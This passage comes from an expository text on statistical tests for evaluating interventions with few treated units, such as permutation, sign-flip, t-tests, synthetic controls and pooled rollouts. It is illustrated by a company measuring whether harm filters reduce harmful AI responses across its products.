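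If there is one treated deployment and the analyst has only one change score per deployment, using the t-statistic does not change the p-value. The farther a deployment's score is from the rest, the less the remaining scores vary, so its t-statistic is more extreme too. Ranking the deployments by t-statistic therefore gives the same order as ranking them by how far their scores are from the rest.

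With two or more treated clusters, the t-statistic version usually rejected too rarely in MacKinnon and Webb's simulations. This kept false positives low, but the test had clearly less power than the comparison of effects, even with 80 clusters. They give no guarantee for small numbers of clusters, because the theory behind the test requires many treated clusters and many controls. They suggest that two treated clusters and 21 controls might be workable but three of each would not be.

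In their real example, MacKinnon and Webb asked whether women in Illinois and Colorado, which had repealed bans on selling contraceptives in 1961, were more or less likely than women in other states to have used the pill by 1965. The ordinary cluster-robust test, which rejects the null hypothesis far too often when only two states are treated, gave a seemingly overwhelming t-statistic of −5.4. A popular bootstrap test, which hardly ever rejects with so few treated states, gave a p-value of 0.55. Comparing Illinois and Colorado with the other pairs among 47 states gave p-values of 0.063 using the estimated effect and 0.056 using the t-statistic.

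### Using only the treated deployments' own spread

A *sign-flip test* does not assume that treated and control deployments vary equally. The analyst subtracts the controls' average from each treated score. If the average effect is zero and the noise is symmetric, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever its variance. The analyst then flips the signs in every combination, as in the test for matched pairs.

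With N1 treated deployments there are 2^N1 combinations of signs. In a two-sided test the real combination and its mirror image always tie, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/2^N1. The test therefore needs at least five treated deployments to reach the 10% level (minimum p = 1/16) and six to reach the 5% level (minimum p = 1/32). In the example with scores of −4.1, −3.0 and −1.9, all three gaps are negative, but p is 0.25 because that is the smallest value possible with three treated deployments.

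The test requires the gaps to be nearly independent. Every gap contains the same error in the controls' average, so this takes many controls. With few controls, the analyst can compare each treated deployment with its own separate group of controls. The test also requires the effects to be symmetric around their average, which they are not if a filter does nothing in most products and prevents a great deal of harm in one.

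Ferman (2021), in *Matching Estimators with Few Treated and Many Control Observations*, simulated what happens when symmetry fails, using 1,000 controls. The sign-flip test's false-positive rate stayed near or below the nominal 10% unless there were very few treated units and the asymmetry was strong. Even then, it did better than the standard test. Ferman also tried both tests on 15 schools in Rio de Janeiro from an experiment's control group, comparing them with schools outside the experiment. None of the 15 had received the programme, so there was no effect to find. The standard test found a significant effect at the 10% level in two of the comparisons, but the sign-flip test found none in either.

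Rustam Ibragimov and Ulrich Müller showed that an ordinary t-test can also be valid when variances are unequal, if the analyst uses stricter critical values. The standard error allows each group its own variance, and the critical values come from Student's t-distribution with degrees of freedom equal to one less than the size of the smaller group. The test is valid for normally distributed scores at certain combinations of group sizes and significance levels, including some with only two treated deployments.

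In the example with three treated products and nine controls, the mean difference is −3.29 and its standard error is 1.00, so the t-statistic is −3.3. With two degrees of freedom, a two-sided 5% test requires an absolute value of at least 4.3, so the t-test doesn't reject the null hypothesis. The rank-sum test gave a two-sided p-value of 0.018 for the same data. With two treated products, the t-statistic would have to reach 12.7 in absolute value.

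A t-test can work with fewer treated deployments than Hagemann's permutation test because it uses the distances between scores as well as their order. Three very noisy treated deployments will all score below the controls one time in eight, but their scores will rarely be close together, so the standard error will usually be large too. In Hagemann's simulations, neither test always had more power, but the permutation test did better when extreme scores were common.

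An average over many conversations is often close to normal, which supports the assumption of normality. But Alvarez and colleagues point out that this reasoning assumes that no shock hits a whole unit at once. If a jailbreak spreads through one product for a month, that product's score can be extreme however many conversations go into it.

### One treated deployment and a limit on its variance

When only one deployment receives the mitigation, a test has to assume some limit on that deployment's variance, because without one the false-positive rate approaches 1/2. The analyst can set the limit by stating how much noisier than the controls the treated deployment might be. Hagemann's *Inference with a Single Treated Cluster* calls this limit ϱ. If ϱ is 2, the treated deployment's standard deviation is at most twice that of every control but one, which may vary less or not at all. There is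 no upper limit on how noisy the controls can be.

The test multiplies the treated score's distance from the controls' average by 1 − w, where w is a number that Hagemann tabulates, and rejects only if the result is still more extreme than every control's distance. With 20 controls, a one-sided 5% test and ϱ = 2, w is 0.502, so the treated deployment must be about twice as far from the average as the most extreme control. If that control is 5 below the average, the treated one must be at least 10 below. For ϱ = 3 it must be about 15 below, and for ϱ = 5 about 26 below.

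Hagemann's tables go up in steps of about five controls, and the smallest listed numbers that work are 10 for a one-sided 10% test, 15 for 5% and 20 for 1%. He recommends that analysts who can't justify one value of ϱ report the largest value at which the result is still significant. A result that stays significant when standard deviations differ tenfold is more convincing than one that does so only up to a twofold difference. The scores still have to be independent and approximately normal.

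Lau and Li proposed a t-test for the same situation in November 2025. Their test statistic is the treated score minus the controls' average, divided by the controls' standard deviation. For common significance levels, if the treated deployment's standard deviation is at most ρ times that of every control, the critical value for a two-sided test is

t × √(ρ² + 1/N0),

where t is the usual critical value from Student's t-distribution with N0 − 1 degrees of freedom. The ρ² allows for the treated deployment's own noise, and the 1/N0 for the error in the controls' average. The approach works at any significance level with as few as two controls, although some cases need a numerical search for the critical value. By comparison, Hagemann's test needs at least 14 controls for a two-sided 5% test with a limit of 2.

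We can apply this test to the treated product that scored −8. The nine controls average 0 and have a standard deviation of 3.12, so the statistic is −2.56. The critical value for a 5% test is 2.43 if ρ = 1 and 4.68 if ρ = 2. The result is significant if the treated product varies no more than the controls, but not if it might vary twice as much. The test stops rejecting once ρ exceeds about 1.06. A permutation test can't get below p = 0.1 with these ten products, so the t-test's rejection at ρ = 1 depends on assuming that the scores are normal.

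Lau and Li ran two sets of simulations with 5, 10, 25 and 50 controls. In the first set, with normal scores, their test and Hagemann's both kept the false-positive rate at or below 5%, and Lau and Li's test usually had more power. Its advantage was largest when the treated unit varied much less than the controls, and narrowed once the treated unit varied more. In the second set, which imitated a difference-in-differences study over ten periods, Conley and Taber's method rejected too often when there were few controls and the treated unit varied more than they did. Ferman and Pinto's method also rejected too often with few controls, even though Lau and Li gave it the true ratio of the standard deviations, and its excess rejections increased as the treated unit's variance fell.

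In these simulations, both tests that limit the variance ratio used the correct limit, so the results don't show how well the tests would do if an analyst set the limit too low. In the example with one treated product and 19 controls, an analyst who assumed a ratio of 1 when it was really 3 would have much the same problem as one who ran an ordinary permutation test.

Lau and Li also reanalysed a study of New York's 1911 law requiring permits for concealable guns, which compared New York with nine other states. The original study's bootstrap gave a p-value of zero for the fall in gun suicides. With Lau and Li's t-test, the fall is significant at the 5% level only if New York's standard deviation was at most 1.03 times that of every control state. That limit may be reasonable, since New York had 9.2 million people and the largest control state had 3.4 million. It would be much harder to defend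 for a small state with the same results.

Lau and Li's method lets the analyst apply the limit to only some of the controls, for example by assuming that the treated unit is at most ρ times as variable as the noisiest half of them. This helps when one or two controls are unusually stable, because a limit based on the most stable control would be very strict. The analyst can report the largest ρ for each possible number of controls without correcting for multiple tests.

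### Choosing a test

The table gives the smallest numbers that allow a two-sided 5% test.

| Method | Treated | Controls | Main assumption about the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conley–Taber, as a permutation test | 1 | 19 | All deployments vary equally |
| Ferman–Pinto | 1 | Many | Known features such as size explain differences in spread |
| MacKinnon and Webb, t-statistic | 2 | About 20 | Similar spread, unless both groups are large |
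| Sign-flip | 6 | Many | Treated gaps are symmetric |
| Ibragimov–Müller | 2 | 2 | Normal, with any variances |
| Hagemann, adjusted permutation | 6 | 6 | Normal or a mixture of normals, with any variances |
| Hagemann, single treated | 1 | 14 | Normal, with the treated one at most twice as variable |
| Lau and Li | 1 | 2 | Normal, with a stated limit on the treated one's variance |

Rejection becomes possible at these numbers, but power may still be very low. Alvarez and colleagues note that with two or three treated deployments, a method designed for one treated deployment can have more power than the methods that allow any variances. The extra power comes from stronger assumptions, so a company shouldn't choose the method for its power alone.

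A company with twelve products that differ greatly in size can avoid most of the problem by treating six of them, if it can do so safely. Hagemann's test then works at the 5% level whatever the variances are, and the ordinary permutation test is much less sensitive to differences between them. If the company can treat only one product, it should choose one that is at least as large as most of the others. The ordinary test is then more likely to miss the effect of a useful filter than to find an effect from a useless one, and a limit of ρ = 1 is easier to defend. If the filter has to go into the smallest product first, the company should report the largest ρ at which its result remains significant, alongside the ratio expected from the products' sizes.

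## Using each deployment's history and pooling several rollouts

The tests so far reduce each deployment to one change score, but a company usually has months of records for every product and may install the same filter several times. An analyst can use the records to build a better comparison for the treated product, or to see how much that product varied before it had the filter. Pooling several rollouts can also give a significant result when no single rollout could.

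### A weighted mix of controls

An ordinary comparison of change scores measures the treated product against the plain average of the controls. A *synthetic control* replaces the plain average with a weighted one. The analyst chooses the weights so that the weighted average tracks the treated product as closely as possible before the rollout. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.

Suppose a company puts a filter in its homework helper. The table gives harmful responses per 10,000 conversations for the helper and two controls.

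| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | After rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 10 | 16 | 9 | 14 | 12 |
| Product B | 18 | 8 | 17 | 18 | 20 |
| ¾ of A plus ¼ of B | 12 | 14 | 11 | 15 | 14 |
| Homework helper | 12 | 14 | 11 | 15 | 9 |

The mix matches the helper exactly in the four months before the rollout and predicts 14 afterwards. The helper had 9, so the estimated effect is −5. Ordinary difference-in-differences gives −6.25 from the same numbers, because it gives product B, which got much worse after the rollout, a weight of one half instead of a quarter.

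Dube and Zipperer (2015) explain in *Pooling Multiple Case Studies Using Synthetic Controls* why weighting the controls can help. Outcomes often depend on shared influences, such as a widely circulated jailbreak, that affect some units more than others. Difference-in-differences assumes that every unit would have responded equally to these influences. A weighted mix of controls that tracks the treated unit through a long history should respond about as strongly as the treated unit does, even if no single control does.

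No weighted average can exceed its largest member, so the method can't match a product with more harm than every control. Dube and Zipperer had this problem with American states that raised their minimum wage, because those states already had some of the highest wages. When the history is short, say four months of data with eleven controls, some weighted average will probably fit well by luck and then drift away from the treated product. More frequent data don't necessarily help, since the weights may then match random noise.

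### The placebo test

A synthetic control gives an estimate but not its likely error. Alberto Abadie and his co-authors, who developed the method, therefore added a placebo test, which usually has four steps.

1. Build the synthetic control for the treated deployment and record the gap between the two in every period.
2. Pretend that one of the controls was the treated deployment. Build its synthetic control from all the other deployments, including the one that really received the mitigation, and record the gaps. Repeat this for every control.
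3. For each deployment, divide the average squared gap after the rollout by the average squared gap before it.
4. Take the share of all N deployments whose ratio is at least as large as the treated deployment's, counting the treated deployment itself. That share is the p-value.

The division in the third step adjusts for controls that no mix can track well, since their gaps will be large after the rollout regardless. Squaring makes the test two-sided, so the analyst must check the direction of the gap separately. The smallest possible p-value is still 1/N, as with simple ranks.

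In November 2026, Liu and Xu set out the conditions under which the test is exact. The analyst has to use the same fitting method, settings and rule for choosing controls in every fit. The treated deployment must stay in the pool of controls for the placebo fits, and the analyst can't drop any deployment because its mix fitted poorly. The statistics from these fits must also be exchangeable when the mitigation has no effect, either because a lottery chose the treated deployment or because the deployments are truly comparable.

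The treated deployment can stay in the pool for the placebo fits because, under the sharp null hypothesis, it is an ordinary untreated product. With twelve products, the treated one's mix can draw on eleven others. If the analyst removed the treated product from the placebo fits, each control's mix could draw on only ten and might fit worse for that reason alone. Keeping it can reduce power when the filter works. If the treated product makes up 30% of a control's mix and the filter lowers the treated product's harm by 10, that control will seem to get worse by 3. This can't produce false positives, because it happens only when the filter has an effect.

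Analysts often drop controls whose fit before the intervention was much worse than the treated unit's. This makes the reference set depend on which unit was treated, the same fault that invalidated the test that left out mixed trios. Choosing the fit's settings by how well they predict only the controls is a subtler form of this mistake, because the settings then suit the controls better than the treated unit.

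Harm from a product like the homework helper falls sharply when school ends. Synthetic controls make such a product comparable with the others only if some mix of other products responds as strongly. In the most extreme of Liu and Xu's simulations with 39 units and a drifting influence, intervals that should have contained the true effect 90% of the time did so 21% of the time with synthetic controls, 30% with difference-in-differences, and 88% with a model that estimated the shared influences directly.

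Liu and Xu suggest a check that uses only data from before the rollout. The analyst subtracts each product's own average, finds the mix of other products that best matches it, and measures how far the product strays from that mix. If the treated product strays further than 90% of the controls, it may lie outside their range. The check has no guaranteed error rate, and it can't detect an influence that was inactive before the rollout.

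### Leaving two deployments out at a time

Lei and Sudijono designed their leave-two-out test for cases where p-value steps of 1/N are too coarse. The test compares the treated deployment with every possible pair of controls. For each comparison, the analyst builds a synthetic control for each of the three deployments from the remaining N − 3 and calculates the same before-and-after ratio. The p-value is the share of comparisons in which the treated deployment's ratio is not the largest. With twelve products there are 55 pairs of controls, so the p-value moves in steps of 1/55 instead of 1/12.

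If every product played such a tournament, any two of the twelve would meet in ten matches, one for each possible third player, and at most one of them could win each match. One of the two must therefore go without a win in at least five of its 55 matches, which gives it a p-value of at least 0.09. So at most one product can have a p-value of 0.05 or less. A fair lottery picks that product with probability 1/12, so the test's false-positive rate is at most 8.3%.

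That is above the nominal 5% and no better than the guarantee for simply rejecting whenever the treated product ranks first. Lei and Sudijono hope the actual rate will usually be lower. Because each match has its own fits, product A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, and in some data sets no product wins 95% of its matches. If this happened in half of the possible data sets, the false-positive rate would be zero in those and 8.3% in the rest, or about 4.2% on average.

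The evidence for this hope comes from simulations. In the experiments with cigarette sales at a nominal level of 2%, the ordinary placebo test could never reject, but the leave-two-out test detected large effects. Its average false-positive rate stayed below 2%, and in most of the simulated data sets it gave no false positives. At the 5% level it also had more power than the ordinary placebo test. Lei and Sudijono have not proved that the average rate stays below the nominal level in general.

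The advantage also depends on refitting. If the analyst gives every product a fixed change score, the product with the most extreme score wins all its matches in every data set, and the false-positive rate is always 1/12. A company with only twelve change scores therefore gains nothing from the leave-two-out test. The guarantee also assumes that every deployment was equally likely to be treated.

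Lei and Sudijono applied the test to one of the best-known uses of synthetic controls, a study of California's Proposition 99, which raised cigarette taxes in 1988. The data cover 39 states, including California. The leave-two-out p-value was 0.024, because California failed to win 17 of its 703 matches. In the ordinary placebo test California ranked first, so its p-value was 1/39, or 0.026. With 39 states, the leave-two-out test has a guaranteed false-positive rate of at most 2/39, or 5.1%, which is close to the nominal 5%.

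This finding holds only up to a Γ of about 1.4, where Γ is the limit on how unequal the chances of treatment can be. The ordinary placebo result holds up to 39 × 0.05, or 1.95. The finer test gave a slightly smaller p-value, but its result is less robust to unequal chances of treatment.

The choice of statistic mattered more than the choice between these two tests. Liu and Xu analysed the same tax using the average gap after 1988, without dividing by the gaps before it. California then ranked third of 39, with a p-value of 0.077. They estimated that the tax cut sales by 19.5 packs per person a year, with an interval from 4 to 35 packs and a guaranteed confidence level of 92.3%.

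In Liu and Xu's analysis of West Germany's income after reunification, the choice of statistic mattered even more. With plain gaps, the intervals excluded zero in none of the 14 years. When they divided each country's gaps by its typical error before reunification, the intervals excluded zero in nine years, because West Germany had been unusually easy to predict. They recommend dividing when units differ a lot in predictability, and choosing the statistic before seeing any post-treatment outcomes. A company whose products vary greatly in size would usually want to divide.

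### Comparing a deployment with its own past

An analyst can also compare the treated product's gap after the rollout with its gaps in earlier months. Andrews (2003), in *End‐of‐Sample Instability Tests*, developed a test for a sudden change at the end of a data series that can be used even with only one observation after the change. Alvarez and colleagues describe how economists have applied the idea to synthetic controls and difference-in-differences. If only the last of T periods comes after the rollout, the p-value is the share of all T gaps that are at least as large as the last one, ignoring signs. For example, if a company has records for 19 months before the rollout and one month after, and the last gap is the largest, p is 1/20.

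This test doesn't require random assignment, and the controls don't have to be as variable as the treated product. Two or three controls may be enough if some mix of them tracks the treated product. A small, erratic homework helper is no longer a problem, because the test compares its change with its own variation over time. Long records also reduce the distortion from adopting a filter after a bad month, since one bad month in 24 moves the average by only 1/24 of that month's excess. Bad luck that lasts beyond the rollout can still affect the result.

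The simple version gives too many false positives because the analyst chose the weights to make the earlier gaps small. The analyst didn't use the month after the rollout to choose them, so that month's gap tends to be larger and looks unusual. In simulations, Zhang (2019), in *Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Multiple Treated Units*, found that the simple test rejected too often. Leaving each month out of the fit that predicts it brought the false-positive rate close to the intended 5%.

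Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2017), in *An Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Method for Counterfactual and Synthetic Controls*, solve the problem by fitting the weights to all the months, including those after the rollout. To test whether the effect was c, the analyst first subtracts c from the treated product's harm in each month after the rollout. If c is the true effect, those months are then like any others, and the fitting shrinks every gap in the same way. The test is exact if the gaps are exchangeable over time, even if the synthetic control is a poor model of the treated product.

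Monthly gaps are rarely exchangeable, since neighbouring months tend to be alike. The test is still approximately valid if the history is long, the model is close to right, the errors are *stationary* (they behave the same way throughout), and the similarity between months fades as they get further apart. The analyst then has to move the whole series round in a circle, which keeps neighbours together, rather than shuffle the months freely. With 21 months before the rollout and three after, there are 24 such shifts, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/24, or 0.042. Free shuffling would allow 2,024 choices of three months and a p-value as low as 0.0005.

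The assumption that errors are stationary is hard to defend when models are updated often. The helper's harm rate may have matched a weighted average of product A (three quarters) and product B (one quarter) only while all three ran on last spring's models. An update can also make a product's harm rate more erratic. With 19 months before the rollout and one after, a one-sided test involves the same calculation as one treated product among twenty. If the standard deviation of the errors doubles after the rollout, a useless filter will appear to work 19% of the time at a nominal 5% level.

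Liu and Xu simulated errors that became noisier after treatment or wandered without returning to a fixed level. In these simulations, intervals from the test of Chernozhukov and colleagues contained the true effect 72% to 76% of the time instead of 90%. Liu and Xu's intervals, which come from comparing units with one another, still contained it at their guaranteed rate because every unit's errors had changed in the same way.

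Updates also shorten the useful history. If a company replaces its base model every three months, it has at most 13 weeks of records on the current one, and a test on weekly data can't give a p-value below 1/14, or 0.071. Daily data would supply more periods, but a jailbreak that circulates for a week would affect seven of them in a row. If a company updates all its products together, comparing them with one another usually works better. Comparing a product with its own past suits a product that has run on the same model for a long time and has no close equivalents.

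### Pooling several rollouts

Suppose a company tests its filter in three rollouts, each with a different group of ten products, and draws lots each time to choose the one product that gets the filter. The treated products rank first, second and second in their groups, so the separate p-values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. A single rollout of this size cannot give a p-value below 0.1.

The three lotteries could have produced 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations of ranks, all equally likely under the sharp null hypothesis. The actual ranks add up to 5. A total of 5 or less can come from three first places (one combination), two firsts and a second (three), two firsts and a third (three), or a first and two seconds (three). These are ten of the 1,000 combinations, so p = 10/1,000 = 0.01.

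| Total of the three ranks | Combinations with this total or less | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.010 |
| 6 | 20 | 0.020 |
| 7 | 35 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 56 | 0.056 |

A test at the 5% level rejects when the total is 7 or less, so its size is 3.5%. If the change scores are normally distributed and the filter lowers harm by two standard deviations, the pooled test detects the effect about 85% of the time, compared with 56% for a test on one rollout with one treated product among twenty. Even two rollouts with five products each make rejection possible, since the smallest p-value is then 1/25.

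Dube and Zipperer developed this approach for groups of different sizes. They divide each treated unit's rank by one more than the number of units in its group, which gives a percentile between 0 and 1, and then average the percentiles. If the treatment never had an effect, the average should be near 0.5. They calculate the exact distribution of the average by treating each percentile as an independent draw from a uniform distribution. This approximation is good for large groups but rough for small ones. In the example with three rollouts, it gives p = 0.016 instead of 0.010, so a company with small groups should count combinations instead.

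American states raised their minimum wages 215 times between 1979 and 2013, not counting federal increases. Dube and Zipperer kept the 29 increases that were at least 5%, followed at least two years without a change, and had at least one year of later data and at least five untreated states for comparison. Many of the 29 had only about twenty comparison states, too few for a two-sided test of a single case to reject at the 5% level. A two-sided 5% test that pools all 29 cases rejects when their average percentile is below 0.395 or above 0.605.

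In the pooled results, a 10% rise in the minimum wage raised teenagers' average wage by an estimated 2.7%, which was significant at the 1% level. For teenagers' employment, the average percentile was 0.497, almost exactly what would be expected if there were no effect. The pooled estimate was that the same rise reduced employment by 0.4%, and the 95% confidence interval excluded falls of more than 1.7%. This interval is much more informative than a failure to reject the hypothesis of no effect in any one state.

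The average would also be near 0.5 if the treated units ranked first in half the cases and last in the other half. Dube and Zipperer therefore tested whether the percentiles were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The employment percentiles were spread evenly, which suggests a small or zero effect everywhere. For wages, they found that the effects differed between cases, as expected if some increases affected more workers than others.

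Their ranks are not covered by Liu and Xu's proof, however, because Dube and Zipperer left the treated state out of the placebo fits.

### When the rollouts are not independent

Multiplying the possibilities, as in 10 × 10 × 10, assumes that the treated products' ranks are independent. Under the sharp null, running a separate lottery in each group guarantees this independence, but sharing controls breaks it. Suppose three products get the filter in the same month and the analyst ranks each against the same nine controls. If those controls happen to have a bad month, all three treated products will rank well.

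If their ranks are again 1, 2 and 2, they hold positions 1, 3 and 4 among all twelve products. The rank-sum test, which accounts for the shared controls, gives p = 4/220, or 0.018. Treating the three ranks as independent would give 0.010, which would overstate the evidence.

Dube and Zipperer considered shared controls the more serious threat to their method, since states that raised their minimum wages at about the same time had many controls in common. To check, they repeatedly drew sets of 29 imaginary laws with the same timing and the same overlap between controls. The critical values hardly changed, because the overlap was only partial. A company that uses the same nine controls for every rollout has complete overlap, so it can't assume its critical values would change as little.

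Shocks shared by the treated products can distort the test more when those products weren't chosen by lottery. Suppose the company picks one product from each of three groups of ten, all three products run on the same base model, and changes in that model affect their scores so strongly that all three always get the same rank as each other. Their ranks then add up to 7 or less whenever that shared rank is 1 or 2. If each rank is equally likely, this happens 20% of the time when the filter does nothing, rather than 3.5% of the time.

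Pooling can't remove a bias that several rollouts share. *Pooling Multiple Case Studies using Synthetic Controls* (Dube and Zipperer, 2016) describes a study that pooled the effects of natural disasters on national income. Income fell significantly after the four deadliest disasters, but two of the four countries had also had political revolutions at about the same time.

When several rollouts draw on one group of controls, the analyst can avoid the independence assumption by reassigning all the treatments at once. Liu and Xu did this with nine American states that had introduced election-day voter registration on different dates and 38 that never had. They drew nine of the 47 states at random, gave them the nine adoption dates and recalculated the average effect on turnout, doing this 999 times in all. The real estimate was an increase of 4.9 percentage points, and 14 of the 999 reassignments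 gave an effect at least as large in either direction. Counting the real assignment as well, p = 15/1,000, or 0.015. The test is exact for the hypothesis that election-day registration changed turnout in no state, if turnout in the adopting states would have been as predictable without it as in any other nine.

A company also has to decide which rollouts to pool before it sees their results. If it tests a useless filter in thirty rollouts, each with one treated product among ten, the treated product will rank first in three of them on average, and pooling only those three would give a p-value of 0.001. Dube and Zipperer criticise an earlier study for analysing New York's 2005 minimum-wage increase but not those of four other states that year, without a clear reason. In their own results for the five states, New York's increase was associated with a sizeable fall in teenage employment, but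 all 29 of their cases together showed almost none.
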